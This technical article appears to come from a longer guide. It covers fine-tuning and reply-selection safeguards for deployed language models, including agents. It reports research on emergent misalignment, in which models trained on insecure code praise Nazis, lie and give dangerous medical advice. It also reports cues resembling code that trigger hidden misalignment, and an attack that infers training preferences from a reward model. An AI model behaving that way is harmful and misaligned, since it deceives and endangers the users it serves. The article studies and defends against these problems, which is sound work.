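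A more surprising side effect is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues write in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, about 20% of its answers to eight questions picked to show the effect were misaligned, compared with 6% of its answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

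Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each open model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, changing the random seed between runs, then compared how the insecure and secure versions completed 240 sentences. The effect reappeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models showed it with both seeds. Those two models each have more than 200 billion weights, so tests on small models could miss the problem.

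The help-desk firm would not train on sabotaged code, but it might train on replies that its judge overrates, such as confident directions to a settings page that doesn't exist. Ordinary bad advice is milder than sabotaged code, and these experiments didn't test small amounts of it. With best-of-N, each overrated reply misleads one customer but doesn't affect the next reply.

Harmful examples in a prompt can misalign a model's answers even when its weights stay the same. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which harmful medical or security examples in the prompt made 2% to 17% of a model's answers on other subjects misaligned. A firm that puts examples in its prompt should check them as carefully as it would check training data, although it can remove them at any time.

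### What careful training can prevent

The simplest precaution is to stop training early. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model every five steps and looked for the last version that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. In five of the seven runs where misalignment had appeared, this version had already learned at least 90% of the task, and in the other two it had learned 75% and 87%. OpenAI's tuning service gave them no access to intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they lowered the learning rate to 3% of its previous value. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance.

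Early stopping worked less well under adversarial prompts. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as its secure-code version, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B did about as badly as its fully trained version. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found no strong run with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. The two results are compatible because stopping early leaves the training loss somewhat higher.

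Other precautions can hide the problem instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. Models given further training on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations also misbehaved when the prompt contained cues related to code.

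A third approach, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable in that setting. Dubiński and colleagues found that similar instructions could later trigger misalignment, even when their meaning was harmless. Training on the model's own outputs reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a related method that prepares the model before fine-tuning. In models fine-tuned on risky advice, it reduced misalignment outside the trained subject from 0.41 to 0.17, about as much as inoculation prompting did.

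Filtering the training data doesn't always help either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers took number sequences written by a misaligned model, removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model could still become misaligned. Samples selected for fine-tuning may therefore transmit a bad trait even if a judge sees nothing wrong with them.

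### When the filter doesn't run, or nothing passes

Selection improves only the replies it handles. Suppose one in 100 of the assistant's replies reveals private information, and selection reduces this to one in 10,000. If 5% of replies bypass the judge, because of an outage or an old script that calls the API directly, the overall rate is about six in 10,000, and about five of those six come from the unfiltered replies. Fine-tuning would improve the old script's replies too, provided that the script called the new model.

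Selection also needs a fallback for batches in which every reply is bad. If each draw has a 10% chance of following the house rule, all 16 draws break it for 18.5% of messages, or about 93 of the firm's 500 a day. When the pessimistic rule described earlier accepts no candidate, it returns one more unfiltered draw, which at the help desk would follow the house rule only 10% of the time. A fixed reply or a transfer to a staff member is safer, but the fixed reply is less useful and the transfer costs more.

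### Safety Game

The *Safety Game* method makes the fallback part of the choice, because a safe refusal is always among the candidates. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh designed it for a model that doesn't know whether a user means well. It works as follows:

1. Score every candidate, including the refusal, for helpfulness and for risk.
2. Subtract the refusal's scores, so that Mᵢ is the extra helpfulness of candidate i and Δᵢ is its extra risk.
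3. Find the probabilities πᵢ that maximize Σ πᵢMᵢ while keeping Σ πᵢΔᵢ at or below a limit T.
4. Draw one candidate with these probabilities. If the solver fails, return the refusal.

Suppose reply A has an extra helpfulness of 1 and an extra risk of 0.1, reply B has 3 and 0.5, and the limit is 0.2. A filter that checks each reply against the limit always returns A. *Safety Game* returns A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time, which raises the average helpfulness to 1.5 and puts the average risk exactly at the limit.

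The limit applies only to the average, so the customer who gets B receives a reply whose risk is well above it. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh suggest returning the most probable candidate if a service needs predictable behaviour, but that can also break the limit. With T = 0.4, the method gives B a probability of 75%, so a service that followed this suggestion would return B every time, with a risk of 0.5.

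The method's own risk scores are also logarithms of probabilities, and averaging logarithms can hide a large risk. For example, an equal mixture of a reply with a 0.02% chance of harm and one with a 50% chance gets the same average score as a refusal with a 1% chance, although the mixture's actual chance of harm is about 25%. A firm can avoid this by using a judge that reports probabilities and averaging those instead.

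Nguyen and Tran-Thanh prove that if every risk score is within ε of its true value, lowering the limit by 2ε keeps the true average risk below T. The factor of two allows for errors in both the candidate's score and the refusal's. A firm would need to know ε, which is hard to establish for a judge that sometimes makes large mistakes.

The method had the best result in 14 of 20 combinations of model and test, counting two ties, against six other selection rules. The table shows results on SORRY-Bench, the 440 unsafe requests from the earlier test with Llama Guard. It gives the share of selected replies that people judged to have fulfilled the unsafe request, so lower is safer.

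| Model that scored the replies | Safest other rule | *Safety Game* |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 27.2% | 5.1% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 29.5% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4% | 16.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.9% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.0% | 41.5% |

On GPT-OSS-20B, the safest rules mostly chose flat refusals, while *Safety Game* chose more informative ones but also far more unsafe replies. Llama-3.2-1B scored the replies too inaccurately for the method to work. Results were better with Llama Guard as an outside judge, which suggests that the problem was the scores rather than the selection rule.

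The method can also return the fallback for a large share of prompts. In one test on factual questions, a version of it returned the fallback, a refusal, 38.1% of the time with Llama-3.2-1B and 16.8% with Llama-3.1-8B.

### Agents and actions that can't be repeated

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by editing files or sending payments. The help desk can draw ten replies and discard nine, but it can't do the same with refunds once they are sent.

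*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions by their effect on the outside world. Looking up an order changes nothing. Renaming a file has an exact inverse. A wrong booking may have no exact inverse but still have an acceptable remedy, such as cancelling for a fee. Sending a confidential email to the wrong person has neither. How a firm can apply selection depends on which of these kinds of action its agent takes.

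The most widely applicable approach is to choose among proposed actions. The agent proposes several next steps, a judge picks one, and the software carries out only that one. This works even for payments, because the proposals are only text until one is chosen. But the judge has to predict the result of each action, and the firm pays for extra proposals at every step. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reduces this cost for coding agents by scoring the first proposal and requesting alternatives only when the score suggests they are needed.

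The other approach runs whole attempts in separate copies of the environment and keeps the best. The judge can then evaluate the outcome of each attempt, but it can't correct a mistake along the way.

In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on six tests of web search, terminal use and software engineering. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge in both. The table gives average scores.

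| Agent | One attempt | Best of three actions at each step | Best of up to three attempts | EditAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 28.5 | 35.1 | 33.7 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.5 | 38.9 | 38.9 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 42.2 | 45.4 | 45.6 | 48.8 |

Both kinds of selection helped every agent, and neither was clearly better overall. The comparison holds the number of candidates constant, but not the amount of computation. Some of the gain may come from the judge's knowledge, since the judge was a stronger model than the agents.

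Sun and colleagues' method, EditAct, did better than either. A specially trained model checks each proposed action and rewrites those it flags as unproductive, along with the reasoning behind them. The agent's weights stay the same, but a customer can't rewrite reasoning that the provider hides. Rewriting only the actions improved the score much less on the terminal test, where the largest agent scored 37.1 without help, 39.7 with only its actions rewritten, and 48.3 with the full method.

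Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested selection among whole attempts on OSWorld, a set of everyday tasks on a desktop computer. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the agent several times from the same starting state, each time in its own virtual machine.
2. Have a vision-language model compare the screenshots before and after each action and describe what changed.
3. Show the judge all the descriptions together and ask it to pick the best attempt.

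Comparing GPT-5 Mini's ten attempts side by side raised the success rate from 49.8% for a single attempt to 60.2%. Scoring each attempt separately, with an adapted version of another judge, raised it only to 50.4%. The best result, 72.6%, came from five attempts by GPT-5 and five by Claude Opus 4.5, and was slightly above the human score of 72.4%.

The judge still sometimes picked a failed attempt when a successful one was available. On the 159 tasks where GPT-5's ten attempts included both successes and failures, the judge picked a success 78.4% of the time according to the official checker. The checker accepts only one predefined solution per task, and a manual review raised the figure to 92.8%. Some of the remaining errors came from overlooking small visual details, such as a minus sign. One attempt cost $0.72 and took about 15 minutes on average, so ten cost $7.20 before any judging.

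Newer agents also benefit from selection. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a judge with 4 billion weights chose among finished attempts and reached 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the gap was smaller, with 78.0% for the judge and 75.6% for the single attempt. The judge did better on both tests than Gemini 3.1 Pro did when it chose from the same attempts.

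These experiments need copies that start out identical and don't affect one another. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues warn that separate virtual machines may still share an email account, cloud storage or a shopping cart. Copying a running desktop also takes time, though *TClone* (2026) reduces this compared with two standard techniques. The firm then has to apply the winning attempt to the real system. It can copy over finished code files, but it has to repeat a simulated booking on the real website, where the price may have changed.

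Some actions should happen only once. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) studies agents that save time by starting a step before its input is certain. It rules out an early start for any step that sends an email or charges a card, however large the expected saving, because running the step again can't undo the first result. The same reasoning applies to running several attempts with live tools.

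For a refund, the help desk could draw ten proposals, check each amount and account against the order, and carry out one that passes. If none passed, it would hand the case to a person. A unique reference number would let the payment system recognise a request repeated after a lost connection and avoid paying twice. Few systems can undo a mistake; *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that only 27 of 435 works provided any means of undoing changes.

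### Keeping the preference data private

A reward model's selections can reveal something about the human choices it was trained on, even when those preferences are kept outside the generative model. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) describes an attacker who wants to know whether a particular comparison was in the training data. The attacker writes prompts that are likely to produce replies similar to the two in that comparison, sends them many times and watches which of the two kinds comes back more often.

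The defence adds random noise to the scores before choosing, to aim for differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. With a privacy parameter of ε, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any reply by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.2 when ε = 0.8.

PrivBoN, the simpler of their two methods, draws the noise from a Gumbel distribution with scale 2Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one person's data can change any score. Choosing the sample with the highest noisy score is equivalent to soft best-of-N with β = 2Δ/ε. Since soft selection can also limit the damage from a flawed judge, the noise may reduce quality little or not at all. In an example by Jain and colleagues with Δ = 0.1, this holds for any ε above about 0.8, but the threshold depends on coverage, which a firm rarely knows.

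Jain and colleagues' second method, PrivITP, adds noise to the pessimistic rule so that the firm can set its caution about the judge and its level of privacy separately. They tested it on Phi-3-Mini, a small model, with 4,096 candidates per question and four reward models. PrivITP kept 84% to 98% of the pessimistic rule's gain in accuracy on grade-school mathematics and 59% to 83% on MMLU, where the gains were small compared with their margins of error.

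The larger difficulty is that the privacy loss adds up with every reply. If each reply uses 0.8 and the firm simply adds the amounts, a total budget of 50 covers 62 replies. PrivITP can use less of the budget when it accepts a candidate early, which let it answer about three times as many questions within the same total. But a budget of 50 permits a factor of e⁵⁰, about 5 × 10²¹, which is almost no guarantee. A help desk with 500 messages a day would need a far smaller loss per reply, and therefore much more noise.

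The guarantee also requires a reliable value for Δ, which is hard to establish for a large neural network. The guarantee protects the people whose choices trained the reward model, but not the customers whose messages the firm sends to the assistant's provider.
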